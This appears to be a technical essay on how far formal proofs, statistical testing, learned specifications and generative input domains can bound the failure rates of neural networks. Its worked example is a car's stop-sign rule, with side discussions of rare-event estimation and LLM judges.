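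Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by drawing images from a distribution that makes failures more frequent, then giving each failure less weight to correct for this. Suppose *f* fails on one image in a million, and the new distribution makes all these failing images 10,000 times as frequent. About 100 of 10,000 samples will then be failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The same number of samples from the original distribution would most likely have included no failures, giving an estimate of zero.

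Multilevel splitting is another way to estimate the probability of a rare event. It treats the event as a chain of less rare ones, so that one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. The engineers take a set of images of stop signs and keep the 10% with the lowest brake scores. They refill the set with copies of those images, vary the copies at random while keeping their scores from rising above the cutoff, and repeat. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept. Webb and colleagues used this method on image classifiers in 2019.

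Much recent research applies such methods to language models, which are used so heavily that even rare failures can happen often. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can occur thousands of times daily. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Most of this work estimates how rare a bad answer is for one fixed prompt.

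The rarest events whose probabilities have been independently checked are in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the unwanted event more often while staying as close as possible to the original. They then sample from the copy and weight each answer by how much more or less probable it was under the original. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ answers to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% standard error. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. They mostly chose events in which a particular word or word fragment appears in the answer, because they could calculate the true probability separately and check the estimate against it.

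For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, the typical 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. For harmful answers with probabilities around 10⁻⁴, a more realistic kind of failure, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that gained only a factor of 10 to 20.

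The main weakness, which all importance sampling shares, is that the copy may learn one way of producing the failure and miss another. For the car, the changed distribution might contain plenty of snow-covered signs and hardly any with stickers. If half the failures come from stickers, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will look wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". By contrast, a proof covers every image in the domain, including the ones nobody thought of.

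Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of training a copy. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to duplicate the partial answers that seem likely to lead to the event and drop some of the rest. They weight each partial answer so that the estimate is correct on average, however they choose which ones to duplicate. On a small story-writing model, they estimated the chance of a toxic story, as judged by a classifier, at around 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 14,336 samples. Their best variants were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and another was less than half as efficient. Estimates from individual runs varied by more than the probability itself. The reference value came from about a million plain samples, which would contain only about 13 toxic stories.

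Rarity is different in the driving network because it always gives the same output for the same image, so chance enters only through the images. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this case in small transformers, for inputs with a total probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It reports that for the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns zero, which could be mistaken for evidence of safety. The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to the values inside the network instead of to the text. It returns zero less often, but it samples from a fitted distribution of those values, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate.

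Engineers can also extrapolate to failures they have not seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each of several hundred prompts produces a dangerous answer. It fitted a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extended the line to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it extends testing to more prompts but not to prompts from a different distribution.

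These methods have a practical advantage over proof, because engineers can run networks that are far too large for verifiers, and even train copies of them. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues ran part of their experiments on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. No verifier has proved a property of a network that large over a comparably wide domain. Plain sampling can even test the network in the car itself, with its real camera, dirty lens and rounding errors, whereas a verifier works on a mathematical description of *f*. Bensalem and colleagues call a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice, because the environment is too uncertain. They recommend statistical guarantees of the form "the error rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ", which they acknowledge are weaker.

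Engineers can also combine proof with sampling. Mangal and colleagues propose using symbolic analysis to reduce redundant samples. Suppose a verifier proves the rule on regions that contain 99.9% of the images from the road and runs out of time on the rest. The engineers can then draw all their tests from the remaining 0.1%. After 10,000 tests there without a failure, the bound is 0.03% of 0.1%, or 3 in 10 million, compared with 3 in 10,000 if the same number of tests were spread over all images. If verification remains too slow to cover a whole domain, this is probably its most useful role. The unproved part is still exposed to distribution shift. If customers encounter those images 100 times as often, the bound rises to 3 in 100,000.

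### Images outside the domain

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that better proof techniques do not remove a mismatch between the description and the world. For the car, the most important part of this description is the input domain. The proof sets the violation rate to zero inside the domain and leaves it completely open outside. All that follows for the road is

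> failure rate under *D* ≤ the probability under *D* that an image lies outside the domain

If 2% of the images the car encounters lie outside the set the proof covers, the proof can only bound the failure rate at 2%, even if *g* and the verifier are perfect. Running 10,000 tests without a failure on images from the same road gives a bound of 0.03%, so in this case testing supports the stronger claim.

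To estimate what fraction of images lie outside the domain, the engineers have to sample. If they check 10,000 images from the road and all of them lie in the domain, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of images fall outside it. This bound comes from the same formula as before and is just as unreliable if the car drives on different roads. When the domain is a list of pixel ranges, it is easy to check whether an image lies in it, and the car can check every image while driving and warn the driver when one falls outside.

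Today's verifiers can handle only small input domains. Many proofs cover only the images in which each pixel differs by at most 1/255 from a given photograph of, say, a road sign. When a car moves a metre closer to the sign, many pixels change by much more than that. Nearly every new image from the road therefore lies outside all of the regions covered by the proofs, so the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 100%.

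## What the proof leaves: the errors of the specification

Real detectors miss signs. If *g* is a real detector, a proof of the stop-sign rule still shows that *f* brakes whenever *g* outputs yes, but not how often *f* drives past a sign. To find out, we have to separate the failures that violate the specification from those that satisfy it.

### The error inequality

Draw an image from the road and suppose it lies in the domain of the proof. If *f* breaks the requirement on this image, the specification either rejects or accepts what *f* does. If it accepts, that is a false acceptance by definition. Therefore

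> P(*f* breaks the requirement) = P(*f* breaks both the requirement and the specification) + P(false acceptance)

*f* cannot break both more often than it breaks the specification, so

> P(*f* breaks the requirement) ≤ P(*f* breaks the specification) + P(false acceptance)

The right-hand side is larger by exactly the probability of a false rejection, where *f* breaks the specification but does what people want.

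A proof shows that the probability of *f* breaking the specification is zero under every distribution on the domain. The only remaining failures are false acceptances, where *f* meets the specification but is still wrong. The solver cannot reduce these, because its constraints describe *f*, *g* and the rule, but not what a stop sign is. Only evidence about the specification can limit them, such as a comparison between the output of *g* and labels that people give the same images.

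Under the stop-sign rule, a false acceptance happens when a sign is present, *g* outputs "no" and *f* drives on. For any *f*, the probability of this is at most the probability that *g* misses a sign.

Some formal specifications assume that false acceptances don't occur. Bensalem and colleagues describe a specification language with a predicate *pedestrian*(*x*), which is true whenever *x* really is a pedestrian. They point out that the language does not consider the predicate's vulnerabilities, such as uncertainty and backdoors. Evaluating the predicate on a real image requires a person or a detector, and both make mistakes.

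False acceptances disappear if the requirement has a mathematical definition. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) defines correctness with a state space, which contains all relevant states of the world, and an observation process, which turns each state into an input for the network. The method divides the state space into small tiles and compares the true values in each tile with bounds on the network's output. This gives an upper bound on the error for every input of interest. The true values come from the states, so the method needs no detector. To do the same for stop signs, someone would have to write down an observation process that produces every image a camera could take of one.

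Engineers can also prove one part of a safety claim and test the other. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives an assumption about the perception network that is enough to make the whole system safe if it holds. Engineers can then test the network against this assumption on labelled images. The assumption is weaker than perfect perception, because it allows any estimate that does not lead the system into an unsafe state. The argument for the car has the same structure, with a proof about *f* and tests of *g* on labelled images.

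### Every sign that *f* misses, *g* misses too

The proof establishes *containment*, meaning that *g* misses every sign that *f* misses. Because this is true of each individual image, it holds under every distribution, including images taken in snow, at night or at one particular junction. An average could not show this, since two detectors might each miss 2% of all signs even though one of them misses most signs at night.

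Containment does not hold the failure rate constant, though. If *g* misses 2% of signs where the engineers measured it and 30% in snow, the upper limit on *f*'s miss rate rises from 2% to 30% when it snows. Containment also does not make *f* better than *g*. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their classification property that a specification network, not the actual label, "decides" the class of an image.

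Suppose *g* misses 2% of images that show a stop sign. The engineers run *f* and *g* on 10,000 independent images of stop signs, and *f* never breaks the rule. By the 3/*n* bound, *f* breaks it on at most 0.03% of such images, so *f* misses at most 2% + 0.03% = 2.03% of them. A proof lowers this bound by 0.03 percentage points, to 2%.

The engineers also have to measure the 2%. If *g* misses 200 of 10,000 labelled signs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 2.23%. That is 0.23 percentage points above the measured rate, almost eight times the 0.03 points that the proof removes. They would need almost 600,000 labelled signs to reduce this gap to 0.03 points. In this example, labelling more signs would tighten the bound more than proving the rule would.

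The comparison changes when *g* is much better:

| Miss rate of *g* | Upper limit for *f* after 10,000 tests | Upper limit for *f* after a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.03% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.031% | 0.001% |

In the last row, the proof improves the limit by a factor of 31. But to show that *g* misses no more than one sign in 100,000, somebody has to label about 300,000 signs and find that *g* misses none of them.

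Evidence about learned specifications is often thin. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares six classifiers that judge whether a chatbot has given in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer. It tests them on 100 prompt-response pairs, using the majority vote of three experts as the reference. Even a classifier that agreed with the experts on all 100 could be wrong on up to 3% of new pairs. The bound on its false acceptances would be looser, because only the harmful responses count towards it.

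### Two cars with the same certificate

Suppose the original *f* misses 1% of signs, independently of *g*. Then *f* drives on at 0.98% of signs even though *g* outputs yes, so the solver finds a counterexample and the proof fails. The engineers could fix this by building a system that brakes whenever *f* or *g* would. It misses a sign only when both networks miss it, which happens for 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of signs. They could also retrain *f* until it copies *g*.

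| System | Signs missed | Stop-sign rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original *f* | 1% | violated |
| Brakes when *f* or *g* would | 0.02% | proved |
| Copy of *g* | 2% | proved |

The systems in the last two rows have the same certificate, although one misses 100 times as many signs as the other. The copy of *g* has a certificate and the original *f* has none, although the copy misses twice as many signs. (Independence is a generous assumption, since networks that learn from similar images tend to miss similar signs.)

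The engineers can tell the two certified systems apart by testing them on the signs that *g* missed, which are about 200 of the 10,000 labelled signs. The copy misses all of them, and the combined system misses about two. These 200 are the only labelled signs worth testing, because we already know from the proof that the system brakes for the other 9,800.

Suppose a third system has a proof and also brakes for all 200 test signs that *g* misses. With 95% confidence, it misses at most 3/200 = 1.5% of the signs that *g* misses. Since *g* misses 2% of all signs, the system misses at most 0.03% of all signs. Testing it on 10,000 labelled signs without a miss would have given the same bound without a proof.

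### Labelling the system's own behaviour

One objection to the whole approach is that the specification looks redundant, because people can label images of signs and check directly whether *f* brakes. If *f* brakes for 1,000 signs without a miss, its miss rate is below about 0.3%, compared with the 2% from the proof. Testing 149 signs without a miss is enough to match the 2%.

I see no good answer to this objection for a single car that drives on the same kind of roads as in the test, with a *g* that misses 2% of signs. The case for the specification is stronger when *g* is very good and many systems use it. *g* receives only the image, so its miss rate does not depend on *f*, and one measurement is enough for every system with a proof. For example, a certification body might label three million signs and find that *g* misses none of them, which would limit its miss rate to one in a million.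 If ten manufacturers then released twenty software versions each, each of the 200 versions would need a proof but no new labels. Testing every version on fresh labelled signs to reach the same bound would take 600 million signs.

The manufacturers could also reuse the labelled images, because whether an image shows a stop sign does not depend on *f* either. If they finish all 200 versions before anyone runs them on the three million images, and no version misses a sign, the bound for all versions together is about 2.8 in a million instead of one in a million. The weaker bound is worth accepting to avoid 200 proofs.

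However, engineers usually test a version, look at the failures and retrain. After a few rounds, *f* may do well on the test images and no better than before on others. At worst, *f* could memorise all three million images and drive past any sign not among them. A proof rules this out, because *f* has to brake on every image in the domain for which *g* outputs yes. The manufacturers can have a copy of *g*, study it and train *f* against it, and the limit of one in a million still holds. So *g* can be public, unlike a test set, which loses its value when developers train on it. This fits the proposal of Xie and colleagues that researchers and companies could set up public repositories of specification networks.

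The evidence about *g* still applies only to the kind of images it was collected on. A manufacturer that mounts a different camera has to measure the miss rate again. If the certification body retrains *g*, the miss rate also has to be measured again, and every manufacturer has to repeat its proofs against the new version.

### When the specification judges outputs

The argument for reuse is much weaker if the specification is a judge of outputs. A detector such as *g* receives the same image whichever driving network is in the car, but a judge receives what the system produced, so its false acceptances depend on the kinds of mistakes the system makes. For example, a harm classifier might catch 90% of the bad answers from an old chatbot because most of them were abusive. If a new chatbot politely recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, we can't infer much from the 90% about whether the classifier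 will catch it.

Suppose we treated the judge's error rates as fixed anyway. Let it flag a share *b* of bad answers and a share *a* of good ones, and let *r* be the share of the system's answers that are bad. It then flags

> *a* + (*b* − *a*)*r*

of all answers. With *a* = 2% and *b* = 90%, this is never below 2%, so the judge would flag at least 2% of any chatbot's answers. But a proof means that it flags none. If a system with such a proof exists, the judge flags 0% of its good answers and 0% of its bad ones, and the rates measured on other systems do not apply to it. Every bad answer from this system is one that the judge accepts.

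A judge's error rate differs between the systems it judges even without a proof. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judge two smaller models' answers to exam questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On engineering questions, Mistral Large accepted 36% of the wrong answers from Gemma 3 12B and 20% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B rejected 25% of the right answers from Gemma 3 and 2.5% of those from Qwen.

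On the biology questions, reusing such rates made the judge's error larger. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, Gemma 3 appeared 21.8 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A method that used human labels for both models correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13.7 points. In mathematics and law, the judges' overall quality did not clearly differ between the two models' answers. But finding this out requires labeling answers from both models, which uses up part of the saving.

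The problem is likely to be worse if developers optimise the system against the judge. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a system that falls far short of the best achievable behaviour, mainly because optimisation moves the system towards behaviour that was rare in the data. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good result, so the outcome in each case depends on whether the error is low enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves two related problems to future work: judges whose error rates vary with the input, and response styles that differ between the answers used to measure the judge and those it later evaluates.

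The safe course is therefore to have people label answers from the system being checked. A judge could still reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small set of human labels to estimate *a* and *b*, then apply the judge to a much larger set of answers. To certify that the failure rate is below a limit α, they check whether the judge flags significantly less than *a* + (*b* − *a*)α of the answers, allowing for uncertainty in *a* and *b*. They derive the conditions under which this works better than using the human labels alone. One of their illustrations uses an α of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

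For the low limits that safety usually requires, the method needs a far better judge. Take α = 0.1% with the same *a* = 2% and *b* = 90%. The judge flags 2.088% of answers from a system at the limit and 2% from a perfect system. These rates are so close that the engineers need to know *a* very precisely. They would have to label nearly 70,000 good answers to give a perfect system even a 50% chance of passing, however many answers the judge evaluates. If they used human labels alone, 3,000 answers without a failure would be enough for a system to pass.

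*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that a corrected judge can give more precise estimates than human labels alone, but the advantage is greatest when about half of the answers are correct. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before they answer, started with 200 human-labeled samples and considered adding labels from a judge. The judge accepted many bad answers, and the paper concludes that even large numbers of such labels cannot replace a modest number of human ones.

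So justifying trust in the judge requires labels of the system's own answers, the same labels recommended in the objection. The proof can then add something only for prompts unlikely to be among the labelled ones.

### Running the specification in the car

If *g* is good enough to define what a stop sign is, the engineers could also install it in the car and have the car brake whenever *f* or *g* would. This is the combined system from the table above, and it satisfies the stop-sign rule by construction, so nobody needs a solver to verify it.

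Running *g* has other advantages over a proof. It works for networks of any size and for every image, including those outside any domain a verifier could handle. It also avoids the rounding problem, because the *g* that brakes the car can be the same program whose miss rate the engineers measured. The car brakes for every false alarm of *g*, but it would also do so with a proven *f*, because the rule requires *f* to brake whenever *g* outputs yes.

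Bensalem and colleagues think a neural network is unlikely to be safe enough by itself, so they recommend adding a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system while it runs. Their proposed monitor compares each new input with groups of earlier inputs on which the network was right or wrong. The monitor can also be mistaken, so it comes with a statistical guarantee.

For the car, I think the objection mostly succeeds. The usual reason not to run *g* would be that it is too expensive or too slow. If *g* needs half a second per image, a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres before it gets an answer. But a network that slow is far too large for today's verifiers to handle over a wide domain. Almost any *g* small enough for such a proof is small enough to run in the car.

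This could change if verifiers improve faster than the hardware in cars, or for devices that must run for years on a small battery. Computation also matters for chatbots, where a large judge may need as much of it as the answer itself. One solution is a smaller judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes specialised judges as cheaper and faster than language models, and "wrong in the same places". One of these specialised judges has a lower error rate the further its stated probability is from 50%, so it could handle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a larger model.

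Some specifications cannot run in the car because they use information that is available only during the proof. For example, the generator from the 2025 verification competition produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a rule could require *f* to brake whenever that distance is below ten metres. The verifier can use the distance because it is an input of the generator, but the car has only the image. A rule can also compare what *f* does on two versions of a scene, such as the same junction with and without rain, but the car encounters only one of them.

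A similar problem arises when a manufacturer wants to replace a large reference network *r* with a smaller network *f*. The manufacturer could install *r* to check *f*, but then it would no longer need *f*.

Finally, a monitor is only useful if there is a safe action to take when it rejects an output. Under the stop-sign rule, the car can brake. But if a judge rejects how *f* steers through a bend at speed, the rejection does not provide a better way to steer, and stopping in the bend may be dangerous. A proof establishes before the car leaves the factory that the judge will accept *f*'s output on every image in the domain, so the car needs no fallback for those images.

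### What false rejections cost

False rejections are part of the term P(*f* breaks the specification) in the error inequality, and a proof sets that term to zero. They cannot cause a missed sign to go undetected, because *f* does what people want in those cases. But they make a proof harder to obtain, and they change the behaviour of the systems that are proved to meet the specification.

Suppose *f* does exactly what people want on every image, but *g* mistakes an advertisement on a bus for a real stop sign. That one image prevents a proof, because a single violation anywhere in the domain makes the claim false. A statistical test, unlike a proof, can allow for such errors. The test of Feng and colleagues raises its threshold by the share of good answers that the judge is expected to flag, although they note that reliable models can still fail it.

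Once a person has judged the image of the bus, the solver returns another image, and this may continue indefinitely. If the domain includes every possible combination of pixel values, many of the images will be noise. Nobody can say what the right answer is for a noise image, so it doesn't help in deciding which network to repair. When Xie and colleagues left out the autoencoder, they could not find any counterexamples that looked close to the original digits.

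The engineers may then retrain *f* to brake whenever *g* outputs yes. That gets them a proof, but it also builds the false alarms of *g* into the car. Suppose *g* raises a false alarm on 1% of images without a sign, and one image in 1,000 shows a sign. Out of a million images, 1,000 show a sign and *g* detects 980 of them. It also outputs yes on 9,990 images without one. The car must therefore brake on 10,970 images, 91% of which show no stop sign. At ten images per second, it would get an unjustified braking command every ten seconds on average. In practice the commands would come in bursts, because neighbouring frames look alike, but the car would still be unsellable. It might also cause accidents, since a car that brakes hard for a poster can be hit from behind.

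Adding a second rule against braking without cause does not solve this. Suppose the rule forbids *f* to brake whenever another network *h*, which detects clear roads, outputs yes. On the bus image, both detectors may output yes, *g* for a stop sign and *h* for a clear road. Every command then violates one of the two rules, so no driving network can satisfy the specification on a domain that contains this image.

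The engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring *f* to brake only when *g* is very confident, or only when two detectors both output yes. Suppose two detectors make errors independently, and each raises false alarms on 1% of images without a sign and misses 2% of signs. Both raise a false alarm on only 0.01% of images without a sign, but at least one detector misses 3.96% of signs, and *f* no longer has to brake for those. Requiring both to output yes therefore makes the proof easier to obtain but almost doubles the limit on missed signs. If *f* has to brake when either detector outputs yes, the limit falls to 0.04%, but *f* has to brake on 1.99% of images without a sign.

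## What "all inputs" covers when the input domain is learned

A grey image of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades per pixel has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values, and almost all of them look like static. A proof over every pixel array must also hold for the static. A proof over only realistic images avoids this, but it requires a definition of which images are realistic, and for camera images that definition is usually a trained model.

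When Xie and colleagues restricted the domain to images that an autoencoder rebuilds with an error of at most ε in every pixel, the counterexamples changed from noise to recognisable digits. The domain therefore contains some realistic images, but it could still leave out most of them. The autoencoder compresses 196 pixels into ten neurons, and even at the loosest setting, ε = 0.14, a single pixel that is off by 0.15 puts a digit outside the domain. This probably excludes many real digits. Xie and colleagues do not report what share of real digits the domain includes, but it could be estimated by running the autoencoder on digits it did not see in training and counting those it rebuilds within ε.

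A learned domain can include images that never occur, or leave out images that do. If it includes unreal images, the solver keeps returning worthless counterexamples, which wastes the engineers' time. Leaving out real images is dangerous, because the proof does not cover them and the solver will never return them as counterexamples.

### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that steers a Cessna 208B along a runway with a camera on its right wing. The images come from a flight simulator. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees, which is the angle between its heading and the runway. A fixed formula then gives the steering angle:

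> φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ

The aircraft should stay on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and move towards the centre. Both requirements are about position, so the specification needs no detector. The hard part is specifying which images the camera can produce when the aircraft is, for example, three metres left of the centreline and pointing five degrees to the right.

Katz and colleagues trained a generator to draw these images. It takes *p*, θ and two latent numbers between −1 and 1, and outputs an 8 × 16 pixel image. The latent numbers stand for whatever else changes the view, mainly how far the aircraft has travelled along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is visible. The steering network takes the generated image as its input, so the two together form one network with four inputs, like the generator problem in the 2025 verification competition.

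The training data were 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator. It was unsuitable for most verifiers, so they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, to imitate it. They also tried training the simpler network directly against a discriminator, but that version seemed to produce only views between two dashes. A proof over its images would still have covered "every input" of the generator, and would probably have been easier because the steering network would have had fewer kinds of image to get right.

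For the proof, they divided the ranges of *p* and θ into 128 bins each, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that the network can choose, over every position in the cell and all latent values. The aircraft moves according to

> new *p* = *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin θ
>
> new θ = θ + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ

where *v* is the speed of 5 metres per second, *L* is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δ*t* is the time step. Inserting the extreme values of *p*, θ and φ gives a rectangle that contains every state the aircraft can reach from the cell in one step. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as a possible successor.

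The proof of the first requirement then works backwards. Every cell beyond the runway's edge is marked as failed, then any cell with a failed successor, until there are no more to mark. The remaining cells are safe, and they include every position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The failed cells on the runway are mostly ones near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards. For these the result is inconclusive, because the rectangles are larger than the sets of states the aircraft can reach.

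For the second requirement, Katz and colleagues worked forwards from all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. The set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and then stayed the same. The aircraft had also behaved well in simulations from nine starting positions, but the proof covers the positions in between too. Because the verification includes all latent values at every step, the proof also covers runs in which the runway's appearance changes abruptly from one image to the next.

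The first verification results showed that the generator often produced images with visible artefacts when a latent number was close to −1 or 1. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both numbers to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. This is reasonable because the proof doesn't need to cover artefacts. But the same step could also remove real images that are difficult for the steering network, which would also make the proof easier. After any such cut, engineers need to check again how well the generator covers real images.

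### How far real images lie from generated ones

Katz and colleagues checked this with a recall metric. For each training image, they used a verification tool to find the closest image the generator can produce. The metric is the share of training images for which this distance is at most some *r*. The distance is Euclidean, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by about 0.09 each. By this measure, the generator they used was clearly better than the one that drew only views between dashes, and the cut to ±0.8 did not make it much worse.

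The metric has two weaknesses. The generator learned from the same 10,000 images, so new images may lie further from the generated ones. All the images also come from the same stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work. Testing new images from the same stretch would fix only the first. If 3,000 of them all lay within *r* of a generated image, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such images lie further away.

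Even then, the proof would not strictly apply to any of these 3,000 images. The generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A little noise on a few pixels is enough to move an image off that surface. Real images therefore lie some distance from the generated ones, and the proof covers them only if it includes a margin for that distance.

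How large the margin must be depends on how sensitive the steering network is. Suppose that moving an image by a distance of 1 changes the estimate of *p* by at most 2 metres and the estimate of θ by at most 5 degrees. The steering angle then changes by at most

> 0.74 × 2 + 0.44 × 5 = 3.68 degrees

For an image at distance *r* from a generated image with the same *p* and θ, the error is at most 3.68*r* degrees. The engineers can widen the range of steering angles in every cell by this amount on both sides and recalculate the successors. If the aircraft still stays on the runway, the proof covers every image within *r* of the generator's output.

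If such an error always pushes in the same direction and the network is otherwise exact, the aircraft settles parallel to the centreline, at the distance where 0.74*p* cancels the error.

| Distance *r* from the closest generated image | Largest steering error | Resulting distance from the centreline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.9° | 1.2 m |
| 0.5 | 1.8° | 2.5 m |
| 1 | 3.7° | 5.0 m |
| 2 | 7.4° | 9.9 m |

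With these made-up sensitivities, the guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway might still hold at a distance of 1, but at a distance of 2 the aircraft could end up at the runway's edge. The claim that it moves close to the centre weakens at much smaller distances.

Getting a reliable value for the sensitivity is difficult. A simple upper bound is the product of each layer's largest amplification. If each of five layers can at most triple a difference, the bound is 3⁵ = 243, although the true maximum may be much smaller. The verifier could instead check all images within *r* of each generated image, but this adds 128 inputs to a problem that was feasible because it had only four. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with noise as future work.

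Engineers who worry only about chance errors can measure the margin in steering angles instead. They run the steering network on new real images with known positions and check whether its output lies in the proven range for that cell, widened by, for example, 1 degree. If the output is within the widened range for all 3,000 images tested, it falls outside for at most 0.1% of such images, and the engineers don't need to know the sensitivity. But this bound applies to single images. A two-minute run at ten images per second has 1,200 of them, so one or two could still fall outside the range.

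For the car, both *f* and the detector *g* need a margin. A real image may push *g* just over its threshold when the closest generated image does not. Let *g* output yes when its score exceeds *t*, and let *f* brake when the brake score is ahead of all the others. Suppose that moving an image by a distance of 1 changes the score of *g* by at most *K* and the lead of the brake score by at most *M*. The engineers then have to prove

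> for every *z*: if the score of *g* on *G*(*z*) exceeds *t* − *Kr*, then the brake score of *f* on *G*(*z*) leads by more than *Mr*

If *g* outputs yes on a real image within *r* of *G*(*z*), then *g*'s score on *G*(*z*) is above *t* − *Kr*, so *f*'s brake score leads by more than *Mr* on *G*(*z*). The lead on the real image can be smaller by at most *Mr*, so *f* still brakes. However, *f* now also has to brake on some generated images for which *g* outputs no, which makes the proof harder and may cause more false alarms. The error inequality also gains a term for the probability that a real image lies further than *r* from every generated image.

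### Changes in weather and light

A generator can also start from a real photograph and change it. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained such generators on pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other, such as the same room in different light. The generator takes a photograph *x* and a list of latent numbers *z*. The learned domain around *x* is the set of all images the generator can produce from *x* when *z* has length at most ε.

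Wong and Kolter set two conditions for a good domain. The *necessary subset* condition requires the domain to contain an image close to the real changed version. The *sufficient likelihood* condition requires the real changed version to have a high probability when *z* is random. A proof covers every image in the domain, however rare, so it needs the first condition. The second matters when engineers draw random images from the generator, for example as extra training data.

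They measured the first condition by the error of the best approximation in the domain and the second by the expected error for a random *z*.

| Type of change | Error of the best approximation | Expected error for a random *z* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated, shifted or skewed digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Common corruptions of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Changes in the lighting of a scene | 0.006 | 0.049 |

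A random image from the generator is thus five to eight times further from the real change than the closest one. Testing *f* on a few random outputs could easily miss the image that resembles what the camera records, while a proof over the whole domain covers it.

It is hard to say whether an error of 0.005 is small enough. If it is a mean squared error, which Wong and Kolter give as an example of a distance, a typical colour value is off by about 0.07, or 18/255. The competition problem from the earlier section allowed changes of only 1/255, so a margin large enough to cover this error may be far beyond what verifiers can prove. We also can't tell from a single figure for a whole dataset how many images have much larger errors than is typical. To support the coverage claim, we need to know the share of new pairs for which the error exceeds the margin.

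Wong and Kolter also prove that both conditions hold if the training objective of their generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, reaches certain thresholds. The approximation error goes to zero in the limit, though they note that real autoencoders may be unable to reach this limit. The theorem explains why the method can work, but the error on new pairs still has to be measured.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used these domains in proofs. They took the first 100 test images that a classifier got right and tried to prove, within 20 minutes per image, that the classifier gives the same answer on every changed version within a radius δ. The radius limits the size of the latent numbers, which determine how strong the change is.

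| Type of change | Proved at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear, digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog, photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur, photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These radii are small compared with the variation the generator learned. After rescaling, each latent number in the underlying model follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With one latent number, a radius of 0.1 contains only 8% of the changes the generator would draw at random, and a radius of 0.5 contains 38%. With several latent numbers, the shares are lower. So a proof for fog at δ = 0.1 covers only the fog closest to the average of what the generator learned. To include 95% of the changes, δ would have to be at least 1.96. The same δ can also mean different amounts of fog on two photographs, because the generator rescales the latent numbers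 for each photograph.

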